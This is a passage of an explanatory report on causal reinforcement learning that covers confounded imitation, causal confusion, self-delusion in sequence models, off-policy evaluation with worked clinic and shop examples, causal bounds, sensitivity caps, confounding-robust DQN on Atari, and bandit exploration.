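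The method can still be useful with more varied video. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that, with a controller trained to translate known actions into codes, planning results were close to those of models trained with action labels. The codes mostly represented changes at particular places in the camera's view.

### A demonstrator who sees more than the learner

Even when the actions are available, a clone can match how often the demonstrator takes each one and still do worse. Bareinboim and colleagues model this with the drone footage, which doesn't show brake lights. The car in front brakes half the time, and the driver behind sees its tail light and always responds correctly. A clone trained on the footage learns only that drivers accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random half the time and earns half the driver's reward.

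The loss can be large enough to make the clone worse than a trivial policy. In the earlier example of the drug that helps only resistant patients, doctors who see blood pressure give it to 29 per cent of patients and save 44 per cent of all patients. A clone that can't see blood pressure gives the drug to a random 29 per cent and saves about 36 per cent, which is less than the 40 per cent saved by never giving the drug.

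A clone can also do better than the agents it copies if it lacks access to a variable they use badly. In the first clinic, the doctors use age badly, so a clone without access to age would do better than they do.

In tests, a cloned policy with this failure stops gaining accuracy on held-out data however many demonstrations it gets, and it earns less reward than the demonstrator even in states the demonstrations cover. The plateau in accuracy alone is weak evidence of the failure, because harmless random mistakes by the demonstrator also cause one.

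Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when a causal diagram guarantees that a clone can match the expert. Their condition concerns back-door paths, which are routes between an action and the outcome that start with an arrow into the action. One such path runs from the driver's action back to the tail light and on to the distance between the cars. Inputs block a path if knowing them removes the association that the path would otherwise create. For every action, at least one of the following must hold:

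- the clone's inputs block every back-door path from the action to the outcome;
- the action no longer affects the outcome once the clone takes all the later actions.

If some subset of the available inputs meets the condition, a clone that uses that subset matches the expert in every environment that fits the diagram. When the clone may use everything recorded before each action, the condition is also necessary. If no subset meets it, every clone fails to match the expert in at least one environment that fits the diagram. The tail-light example fails the condition because nothing in the footage blocks the path, and recording the light would fix this.

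The second option covers mistakes that a later action can make harmless. Suppose the first of two actions affects the outcome only because the expert takes it into account when choosing the second. If the clone instead chooses its second action using other information that meets the condition, copying the first action badly does not affect the outcome.

Using more inputs is not always safer, because some inputs create misleading associations instead of blocking them. Bareinboim and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs on 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams. When the condition could be met, choosing inputs by it gave average gaps from the expert of 0.04 to 0.05 per cent. With the usual choices, the average gap reached 0.27 per cent. All these gaps are tiny, probably because strong confounding is unusual in randomly drawn models, so they are a poor guide to cases like the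 tail light, where the clone loses half the reward.

### A by-product that predicts the action

A clone can also fail when its inputs contain everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A clone trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

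Ordinary testing misses the problem because the errors are rare. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, the video has 30 frames a second, and the brake light follows the pedal by one frame. A clone that copies the light is wrong on two of the 1,800 frames in each minute, one when braking starts and one when it ends. It is right on 99.9 per cent of frames, even though it misses the moment when the driver decided to brake.

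The previous action often has the same role as the light, since people tend to continue what they are doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two driving clones in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and gave one of them the car's recent positions as an additional input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unused data (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
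| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with more information predicted the demonstrators better but did worse on all three driving measures, although the collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the higher figure. In causal confusion, an additional input improves predictions on recorded data but makes the driving worse, which distinguishes it from the case of the missing tail light.

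To find out which inputs the expert really used, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try one by one, so they run a limited number of episodes with different subsets and use regression to estimate how much each input helps or hurts. Alternatively, they ask an expert about the states where the subsets lead to the most different actions.

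On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial episodes brought the clone close to the performance of one that had never seen the by-product. The version with expert questions needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. On Atari games, only the version with trial episodes worked. The method needs inputs that separate causes from by-products, which raw pixels don't. De Haan and colleagues tested it only on tasks where they had added the by-product themselves.

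Other remedies use different information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action, so it can train using only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find inputs that the clone should ignore, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking.

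The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists current cases in driving and robotics, including cars that stay stopped whenever they are already stopped and robots that act on the camera angle instead of their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

Practice in the real environment is the most general correction, because an agent that stores all its own inputs can learn what its actions do. A clone that brakes only when the light is on soon learns that this earns a poor reward. But practice can't supply information that the agent doesn't observe. In the drug example, practice would lead the clone to stop giving the drug, which would raise survival from 36 to 40 per cent, still below the doctors' 44. If the driving agent can't see the tail light, every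 policy earns half the expert's reward, however long the agent practises.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Hidden causes create a further problem for sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item from everything that came before. An expert's past actions are evidence of what the expert knew. A model trained only to predict experts treats its own past actions as the same kind of evidence, even though it chose them without the expert's knowledge. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors delusions.

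The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert cannot tell which box is right, so it picks each with probability one half. But in the records, the expert found the prize every time it opened box 1. Once the model has picked box 1, it therefore predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. The model has used P(prize | box 1) instead of P(prize | do(box 1)).

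Over many rounds, the error can prevent learning altogether. In Ortega and colleagues' second example, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the model starts with no preference, plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

| Probability that machine 3 is best | Own action treated as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
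|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After the loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The loss should make machine 3 less likely to be the best, but the model raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.33. This happens because the choice of machine 3 counts six to one in its favour over each of the others, while the loss counts only three to one against it. The probability would keep rising even if every play of machine 3 lost.

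Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When actions were treated as evidence, the agent settled on the best machine in one run and on wrong ones in the other two. It ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs when actions were treated as interventions.

A language model can go wrong in the same way. A doctor who writes a diagnosis has probably examined the patient. If a model guesses the same diagnosis and then continues the text as a doctor's notes would, it treats its guess as the result of an examination. The error is small when the rest of the text already contains the relevant facts.

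Fixing the problem during training requires the model to choose its own actions while an expert says what they would have done at each point. Training then raises the probability of the expert's answers, and the model learns that its own earlier actions carry no information about the hidden facts. DAgger collects the same kind of answers for a different purpose.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. Once the model chooses a different action from the one on record, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have faced a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues stress that this remains true even with unlimited data, unless one adds assumptions about the hidden cause.

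*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that further training a model on its own output reduced its delusions in a game with a 15-digit binary padlock code. The last five digits change from game to game, so a model can't learn them from recorded games, and choosing them one after another produces delusions.

The evidence from current language-model agents is less direct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning and added one sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The sentence was phrased as the agent's own second thoughts and contained no new observation. The researchers measured how often the agent switched to that move in 201 cases where it would not otherwise have made it.

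| Agent's probability for its eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 and above | 62.5% |

An unsupported statement in the agent's own voice therefore often changed its action. But the researchers wrote the statement, and it made an explicit claim about the game. A direct test for delusions would keep the agent's own choices in the record, label them as either the agent's or an informed expert's, and compare the agent's predictions under the two labels.

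## Estimating the effects of actions from logs

A log that includes rewards supports more than copying. A learner can use it to estimate how well an untried policy would do, which is called off-policy evaluation, and then choose the policy with the best estimate. No patient has to receive a bad treatment along the way. The danger is a hidden cause behind the recorded choices, so it pays to work in this order:

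1. Draw the causal diagram, including a dashed arrow wherever a hidden common cause is plausible.
2. Ask whether the effect is identifiable, which means that all models with this diagram and this log agree on it.
3. If they agree, estimate the effect with the formula that the diagram justifies, and check that enough records bear on the new policy.
4. If they disagree, calculate causal bounds and decide whether they are narrow enough to act on.

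It is tempting to start at step 3, because the software runs just as smoothly on a misleading log as on a sound one.

### Weighting the records

The easiest case is a diagram with no unobserved confounder. Each recorded action then depended only on the recorded history and on chance.

The probability of an episode in such a log is a product of two kinds of factors. Some belong to the environment, such as the chance that a patient responds to a treatment. The others belong to the behaviour policy, written b, such as the chance that the doctor then changes the treatment. A new policy π replaces the second kind and leaves the first alone. If we divide the episode's probability under π by its probability in the log, the environment's factors cancel:

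weight = π(x₁ | history) / b(x₁ | history) × π(x₂ | history) / b(x₂ | history) × …

Multiplying each reward in the log by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the expected reward of π. This method, called importance weighting, or inverse propensity weighting in statistics, also underlies the earlier argument about perfect clones. It needs no model of the environment, but it does need b. A program that chose the logged actions may have stored their probabilities, but for human doctors b has to be estimated from the log.

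Bareinboim and colleagues use a two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence as their running example. A patient starts with either therapy or medication, and after two months the doctor either continues that treatment or moves the patient to a more intensive plan. Suppose a log covers 200 patients, half of whom were randomly assigned to start with therapy. The patients' results were as follows:

| After therapy | Second step | Patients | Recovered |
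|---|---|---|---|
| Responded | continue | 30 | 24 |
| Responded | intensify | 10 | 7 |
| Did not respond | continue | 40 | 12 |
| Did not respond | intensify | 20 | 10 |

The new policy starts everyone on therapy, continues it for those who respond and intensifies treatment for the rest. In the logs, 50 patients were treated this way, and 34 of them (68 per cent) recovered. That figure overestimates the policy's recovery rate because doctors followed the policy more often with patients who had responded. Those patients make up 60 per cent of the 50 but only 40 per cent of everyone who started therapy.

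To correct the mix of responders and non-responders, each patient who received the policy's treatments is weighted by the inverse of their probability of receiving them. That probability was 0.5 × 0.75 for a patient who responded, which gives a weight of 2.67, and 0.5 × 0.33 for one who did not, which gives a weight of 6. Patients who received other treatments get a weight of zero. The estimate is (24 × 2.67 + 10 × 6) / 200 = 0.62.

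### Working back from the last decision

The value recursion, also called dynamic programming, gives the same figure. It starts at the final decision and takes the average reward for each history and action, which is 0.8 for continuing with patients who responded and 0.5 for intensifying with those who did not. It then moves back to the first decision and averages these values over whether patients respond to therapy, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

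In a Markov decision process, the same step reads

Q(s,x) = R(s,x) + γ Σ P(s′|s,x) Σ π(x′|s′) Q(s′,x′)

where R is the average reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sums run over next states s′ and next actions x′. Q(s,x) is the total reward to expect after taking x in s and following π from then on. If the learner takes the highest Q(s′,x′) instead of the average under π, the recursion finds the best policy as well as its value. In the table, the best second step is the one the new policy already takes, since 0.8 beats 0.7 and 0.5 beats 0.3.

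Neither method can detect a hidden confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues apply both to the first clinic's log, and each gives a recovery rate of zero, instead of 0.4, under treatment 0.

### When few records match the new policy

Both methods also need overlap, meaning that in each situation the behaviour policy sometimes took each action the new policy would take. Weak overlap produces large weights, so a few patients largely determine the estimate. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 200 patients it is 200² / 933, or about 43, so the estimate is roughly as precise as an average over 43 patients who were all treated under the new policy.

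Long episodes make this much worse. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy is deterministic. On average, only about one episode in a million (2²⁰) will match the new policy at every step, so a log of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a match. If it contains none, the estimate is zero. If it contains one with a reward of 1, the estimate is about 105, even though the highest possible value is 1. These errors average out over many hypothetical logs, but an analyst with only one log cannot rely on that.

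Capping the importance weights reduces the estimate's variance but biases it towards the behaviour policy. Dividing the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of episodes, keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns.

The value recursion often works better because it doesn't need whole episodes to match. With two states and two actions, those 10,000 episodes contain 200,000 steps, and the learner can pool every visit to the same state. This requires the state to be Markov. If yesterday's treatment still matters today and the state omits it, the recursion wrongly combines steps from episodes with different treatment histories.

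With many states, the learner usually fits Q with a regression or a neural network, which extrapolates values for actions that the log barely covers. An engineer who checks only the final estimate may not notice this. Poor coverage is easier to notice with importance weighting, where it can produce weights as large as a million.

### Adjusting for recorded causes

If a variable affects both the action and the outcome and the log contains it, the learner can adjust for it. For a single action, with z the recorded cause, the back-door formula is

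E[Y|do(x)] = Σ E[Y|x,z] P(z)

In the earlier example of the drug that helps only resistant patients, z is blood pressure, which is high in 23.75 per cent of patients. All patients with high blood pressure survive on the drug, as do 1.6 per cent of the others. The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25, the true survival rate if everyone takes the drug.

The misleading 74 per cent in the log is an average of the same two survival rates with different weights, because 74 per cent of the patients who got the drug had high blood pressure. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes confounding as this difference in weights. The observed reward is an average weighted by how common each cause is among cases that received the action, P(u|s,x), while the imposed reward is weighted by how common each cause is among all cases, P(u|s).

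For a series of actions, the learner needs the sequential back-door condition. This condition requires that, for each action, the recorded history before it blocks every back-door path from it to the reward, assuming that all later actions already follow the new policy. This assumption removes paths that ran through the doctors' later choices. When the condition holds, both importance weighting and the value recursion give the right answer if the log is large enough.

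The condition can hold even when hidden causes affect the actions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden cause influences both a patient's symptom midway through treatment and the doctor's second treatment. The symptom doesn't affect recovery, so the hidden cause doesn't bias the estimate. The initial condition and the treatments are each coded 0 or 1. Patients recover with probability 0.9 if the second treatment is the opposite of their initial condition, and 0.1 otherwise. (The printed reward equation uses the first treatment, but the table and results require the second.) In the log, half of all patients recover. One possible policy matches the first treatment to the initial condition and gives the opposite as the second. Patients who received both of these treatments and recovered make up 22.5 per cent of the log. Each has a weight of 4, so the estimate is 0.9, which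 is the policy's true recovery rate.

A causal diagram is useful in practice because people can dispute its assumptions. A doctor may have no opinion on whether a log is "unconfounded", but can say whether a symptom that appears partway through treatment affects recovery.

### The front door

Sometimes the confounder is missing from the log, but the log does record how the action works. Suppose doctors recommend a tablet that anyone can buy, and they recommend it mostly to frail patients. Frailty isn't in the log, but whether the patient took the tablet is. The recovery rates are:

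| | Took the tablet | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Not recommended | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Doctors recommended the tablet to half of the patients, and 80 per cent of that half took it, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The recovery rate was 0.44 with a recommendation and 0.56 without one, so recommending the tablet looks harmful.

The front-door method splits the effect into two links, from recommendation to tablet and from tablet to recovery. No hidden cause connects the recommendation with taking the tablet, so the rates of 80 and 20 per cent are already causal. Frailty confounds the second link, but only through the recommendation, which the log records, so the learner can adjust for the recommendation. The recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.60 if everyone took the tablet and 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.40 if nobody did.

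Joining the links gives 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56 if doctors always recommend the tablet and 0.44 if they never do. These are the two rates in the log the other way round. With w for whether the patient took the tablet, the formula is

E[Y|do(x)] = Σ P(w|x) Σ E[Y|w,x′] P(x′)

where the outer sum runs over w and the inner one over x′, the actions in the log.

The result assumes that two arrows are absent from the causal graph. The recommendation must affect recovery only through the tablet, so it must not, for example, prompt patients to rest. Frailty must not directly affect who takes the tablet. If frail patients follow advice more faithfully, the formula gives a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

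The back-door and front-door adjustments are two cases of a general procedure called the do-calculus. It has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(x), and the diagram determines when each applies. One rule drops an irrelevant observation, another replaces an imposed action with an observed one when no back-door path is open, and the third drops an action that has no effect. If some sequence of steps removes every "do", the remaining expression can be computed from the log. The rules are complete, so if no sequence works, no such formula exists for that diagram. Algorithms can determine whether a formula exists in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the diagram.

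### Proxies for a hidden cause

The log may also contain a proxy for a hidden cause. Suppose it doesn't record patients' risk, but does record flags that nurses give to 80 per cent of high-risk patients and 20 per cent of the others. If 44 per cent of treated patients have a flag, the share h of them at high risk satisfies 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.44, so h is 0.4. The learner can recover the outcomes of each risk group in the same way and then use the back-door formula. If nurses flagged half of each group, however, the equation would hold for every h, so the learner could not find h from the flags.

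In practice, these error rates are unknown. Proxy methods instead use a second proxy for the same cause and assume that the two proxies are related only through that cause.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply the idea to sequences, with the previous and the current observation as the two traces. Their argument starts from a product of probability tables:

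P(current observation | previous) = P(current observation | full state) × P(full state | previous)

The full state combines the observation with the hidden context. If the tables have inverses, the learner can rearrange products of them until every table involving the full state cancels. This leaves a formula for the reward of a new policy that uses only recorded quantities. The context has to persist over time, because if it changes independently at every step, the previous observation gives no information about it.

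Venkatesh and Malikopoulos test the method on a simulated intensive-care unit with four recorded levels of health, three treatments and a hidden risk profile, either low or high. Over 1,000 simulated nine-hour episodes, the learned policy received about 1.4 per cent more reward than a naive learner's policy. The model's forecasts of patients' health were also more accurate from the second hour on.

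The test gives the theory only weak support because it violates the central assumption, that the table of full states given the previous observation has an inverse. Four levels of health and two risk profiles make eight full states, so the table has eight rows and four columns, and only a square table can have an inverse. The assumption fails in this set-up whenever the hidden context has more than one value, though proxies built from a longer stretch of history might have enough distinct values to avoid the problem. The method also corrects only the rewards. It leaves the transitions as the doctors' choices produced them, although the hidden risk affects those too.

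da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a much larger gain for their own proxy method, with 65 per cent more reward under confounding. They also designed the test environments, and a proxy can be as informative as its designer likes.

### The inventory log

The shop from the start of the report has none of these ways out. Write the stock level S as 1 for full and 0 for empty, and the action X as 1 for ordering. D is the unrecorded disturbance (probability 0.9) and F the price fluctuation (probability 0.1). The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Bareinboim and colleagues' equations for a day are

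X = S ⊕ D

Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ D ⊕ F

Substituting the manager's rule into the profit equation gives Y = S ⊕ S ⊕ D ⊕ D ⊕ F. Anything combined with itself is 0, so Y = F, and the average profit in the log is 0.1 everywhere.

To find what a machine would earn with the rule "action equals state", we replace the manager's equation with X = S. Then Y = S ⊕ S ⊕ D ⊕ F = D ⊕ F. The disturbance D no longer cancels, so the shop makes a profit when exactly one of D and F is present, which gives the earlier figure of 0.82 a day.

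Reweighting the log cannot reveal this. Importance weights depend on recorded states and actions, and the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of the two, so any weighted average is also 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value recursion gives every action in every state a total discounted profit of 1, so it ranks all policies equally.

The log contains no record of the rule of matching the action to the state working. The manager's action matches the state only on the one day in ten without a disturbance. On the other nine days, matching the state would usually have worked, but the manager always did the opposite.

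A different shop could produce the same log. In that shop, profit occurs by chance, with probability 0.1 each day, and orders affect only the next day's stock. The policy "action equals state" would earn 0.1 there and 0.82 in the real shop, so the effect is not identifiable from the log. The log records no intermediate step that would allow front-door adjustment, and it has no usable proxy because the disturbance is new every day.

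### Bounds that need no assumption about the confounder

When an effect isn't identifiable, the log still limits it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and split the population into the people who received action x and the people who did not:

E[Y|do(x)] = E[Y|x] P(x) + E[Y_x | not x] (1 − P(x))

The log contains everything on the right except E[Y_x | not x], the reward that x would have brought to those who got something else. That unknown lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to each extreme gives the natural bounds:

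E[Y|x] P(x) ≤ E[Y|do(x)] ≤ E[Y|x] P(x) + 1 − P(x)

Their width is 1 − P(x), the share of people who did not receive the action.

| Case | P(x) | Seen in the log | Natural bounds | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic, treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| First clinic, treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Shop, action equals state | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.82 |
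| Shop, action opposite to state | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.18 |

The ranges contain the true effects, even in rows where the log's averages are far off. A larger log won't narrow the ranges, because their width comes from the unknown outcomes of actions that were not taken.

Natural bounds can't be used to prove that one action is better than another. The lower bound for action A is at most the share of people who received A. The upper bound for any other action B is at least the share who did not receive B, which includes everyone who received A. The ranges for A and B therefore always touch or overlap.

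These bounds become useful when combined with other information. If a trial finds that 40 per cent of patients recover under treatment 0, the clinic needn't test treatment 1, whose recovery rate can't exceed 30 per cent. An exploring agent can use the same comparison to drop actions early. Knowledge of the subject can also tighten the bounds. If no group of patients with this disease ever recovers at a rate above one half, the upper bound for treatment 0 falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

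### Capping the strength of the hidden cause

Natural bounds allow for a hidden confounder of any strength, including one that decides every action. A sensitivity model limits that strength. In a common version, the engineer assumes that knowing the confounder would change a person's odds of receiving the action, as calculated from the log, by at most a factor of Λ. With Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and as Λ grows, the ranges widen towards the natural bounds.

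In the tablet example, if the log did not record who took the tablet, it would show only a recovery rate of 0.44 among patients who got the recommendation and 0.56 among the rest, with half of the patients in each group. It would not show how the second group would have done with a recommendation. The cap allows the learner to reweight patients from the first group to resemble the second, provided that each weight lies between 1/Λ and Λ and the weights average 1.

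With Λ = 1.2, at most 0.44 × 1.2 = 0.528 of the second group would have recovered. The overall recovery rate with a recommendation is then at most 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.528 = 0.484. The other limits follow in the same way.

| Cap Λ | Always recommend | Never recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.73 |
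| none | 0.22 to 0.72 | 0.28 to 0.78 |

The ranges overlap only when the cap exceeds about 1.27. Below that, "never recommend" appears best. But doctors recommend the tablet to 80 per cent of frail patients and 20 per cent of the others, so frailty changes the odds by a factor of 4. An engineer who chose a cap of 1.2 would have reached a wrong conclusion that looked robust.

The cap can't be estimated from the log, so somebody has to choose it. One way is to leave out a recorded cause, such as blood pressure, and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. The engineer can then ask a doctor whether anything unrecorded could plausibly change the odds more. Another way is to report the tipping point, here 1.27, and let readers judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is likely. A small experiment can show that the cap is too low if the measured effect falls outside the range,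 but an effect inside the range doesn't show that the cap is high enough.

The first clinic shows that assuming any finite cap can mislead. Its doctors decide strictly by age, so knowing a patient's age changes the odds of treatment by an infinite factor. Nobody in the log recovered under treatment 0, and reweighting zero recoveries still gives zero, so every finite cap puts the effect of treatment 0 at exactly 0.

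In sequential problems, the cap also compounds, so a factor of 1.2 at each of ten steps allows a factor of about 6 over the episode. The engineer must then decide whether the hidden cause could act in the same direction at every step.

### Worst-case planning in twelve Atari games

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build natural bounds into the value recursion and scale the result up to video games. Their recursion calculates a lower bound on the value of each action:

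Q(s,x) = P(x|s) [R(s,x) + γ Σ P(s′|s,x) max Q(s′,x′)] + (1 − P(x|s)) [a + γ min max Q(s′,x′)]

The maximum is over next actions x′, the minimum is over next states s′, and a is the lowest possible reward. The first bracket is the ordinary recursion, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes x in the current state. For the remaining cases, the learner assumes the lowest reward followed by the worst possible next state.

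In a game, the state is an image and Q is a neural network. DQN is a standard method for training such a network from stored steps of play. The causal version of DQN updates every action at each step, not just the one the demonstrator took. The demonstrator's action gets the usual target, the reward plus the value of the next state, and all the others get the worst-case target. The program can't check every possible image to find the worst state, so it samples some states and uses the lowest value it finds.

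Li and colleagues used twelve Atari games and a strong demonstrator that sees the whole screen. They mapped which parts of the screen the demonstrator relied on and hid some of them from the learner. In Pong, the learner can't see the opponent or the score. The opponent's position is then a confounder, because the demonstrator plays the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the record than they are. In Boxing, they hid the right half of the ring, and in Gopher, they hid the tunnel where the animal digs.

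The comparison included three ordinary DQNs. One learned from the demonstrator's play, another did the same with a memory added, and a third learned from its own play on the masked screen. Each program trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
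| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Mean share of demonstrator's score, all 12 games | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The DQN with memory averaged 0.09. The causal DQN scored highest among the four learners in all twelve games and beat the demonstrator in seven. It also adapted its play to what it could observe. In Gopher, the demonstrator follows the animal underground, while the causal DQN waits near the middle and moves when the animal surfaces.

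Hidden confounding may not explain all of these large differences. An ordinary DQN trained on another player's data tends to overestimate the value of actions it has rarely seen, even without hidden confounding. The worst-case target lowers those estimates and keeps the learner close to a strong demonstrator. A comparison with behavioural cloning, or with an offline method that is conservative for reasons unrelated to confounding, would help to separate this effect from that of confounding.

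The masks also left enough of the screen visible for a good policy. Li and colleagues note that a Pong player can win without watching the opponent or the score. The DQN that plays the game itself usually starts to improve after about three million steps. The experiment therefore shows that the causal version learns faster from a good demonstrator, but not which would do better with long training.

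### The price of planning for the worst case

If the recursion's bounds are accurate, the policy it chooses is guaranteed to achieve a return of at least the calculated lower bound in the real environment. But that bound can be very low, and the policy can be far from the best one.

On the inventory log, the recursion selects the action opposite to the state. The manager took that action on 90 per cent of days, so its guaranteed profit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 a day, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for "action equals state". The opposite rule actually earns 0.18 a day, which is more than the manager's 0.1 but far less than the 0.82 that "action equals state" earns. In the first clinic, comparing lower bounds also selects the worse drug, treatment 1, because its lower bound is 0.1 and that of treatment 0 is zero.

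In general, the less often the demonstrator tried an action, the lower its worst-case value, so worst-case planning favours actions the demonstrator took often. That is sensible when the demonstrator was good, as in the Atari games, but it loses a lot of reward when the demonstrator was systematically wrong.

A different rule for handling the same bounds can reverse the choice. Suppose the clinic wants to limit its regret, meaning the recoveries it could lose by picking the wrong treatment. Picking treatment 1 could lose up to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while picking treatment 0 could lose at most 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, so the clinic picks treatment 0. This is right in the first clinic but wrong in the second, which has the same log but where treatment 0 never works. The choice between the rules can't be made from the log, because it depends on whether a missed improvement is as bad as a new harm, and a hospital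 and a shop may well disagree about that.

For the shop, a short trial is better than either rule. Imposing "action equals state" for ten days would produce six or more profitable days about 98 per cent of the time. If the rule's true rate of profitable days were only 0.19, the highest rate possible for the opposite rule, six or more profitable days would occur in about one trial in 200.

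## Running experiments and choosing which to run

A ten-day trial can show what can never be learned from the shop's log, because a machine sets the orders during the trial instead of the manager. An agent that can run such trials still has to decide which variables to set, how to set them, and how long to explore.

### Why a known rule removes confounding

Bareinboim and colleagues recount that farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, so treated plots gave better harvests partly because the soil was better. To remove this confounding, the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced randomisation in the 1920s, allocating the pesticide to plots at random.

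Like do(x), the agent's rule replaces the equation that used to produce the action. The new equation is X = g(S, R), where S is the recorded state and R is a random number the agent draws. This equation contains no hidden cause, so the plain average of an action's rewards among cases with the same recorded state estimates E[Y|s,do(x)].

In the shop's log, the manager's action matches the stock level only on days without a disturbance. If a machine chooses each order by coin toss, there will be a disturbance on about 90 per cent of the days with a match and on the same share of the days without a match.

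The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as the agent accounts for its probabilities. The rule can also depend on earlier results, provided that earlier cases carry no information about the hidden cause in the current one. But the agent has to try every action of interest.

### How long to explore

The simplest experiment randomises for ever. In the first clinic, where treatment 0 cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 cures 10 per cent, a permanent coin toss loses 0.15 recoveries per patient compared with always giving treatment 0. The running total of such losses is the cumulative regret:

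R(T) = T × E[Y|do(x*)] − Σ E[Y|do(x_t)]

Here x* is the best action, x_t is the action in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent is not improving.

An explore-then-commit trial randomises for the first N rounds and then sticks with whichever action had the higher average. For two actions whose expected rewards differ by Δ, Bareinboim and colleagues give the limit

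R(T) ≤ NΔ/2 + TΔ exp(−NΔ²/8)

The first term is the loss from exploring and the second is the risk of committing to the wrong action. In the clinic, a trial with ten patients on each drug loses three recoveries and has a 5.5 per cent chance of selecting the worse drug, if ties are settled by a coin toss. With 20 patients on each, the trial loses six recoveries and the chance of error falls to 1.1 per cent. Over 1,000 patients, the expected total loss is 19 recoveries with the smaller trial and nine with the larger one. A trial with 50 patients on each drug would lose 15, almost all of them during the trial.

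The best length depends on the gap Δ and the total number of rounds T, which the agent usually doesn't know. Minimising the worst-case limit on regret gives N = (8/Δ²) ln(TΔ²/4), or 2,021 rounds when Δ = 0.1 and T = 5,000. (Bareinboim and colleagues print 878, which comes from using base-10 logarithms.) In their simulation, the best of five lengths between 100 and 900 was 500. The formula's length was far too long because the formula minimises the worst-case limit rather than the actual regret.

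Upper-confidence-bound exploration, or UCB, needs neither number. Before each round, the agent gives every action a score:

score(x) = average reward of x so far + √(2 ln t / N(x))

N(x) is the number of times the agent has tried x, and t is the current round. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the agent tries x and grows slowly while it doesn't. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries every action at least once.

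Suppose the clinic's agent has treated 100 patients, and that 31 of the 78 on treatment 0 recovered, as did 2 of the 22 on treatment 1. The next two patients do not recover.

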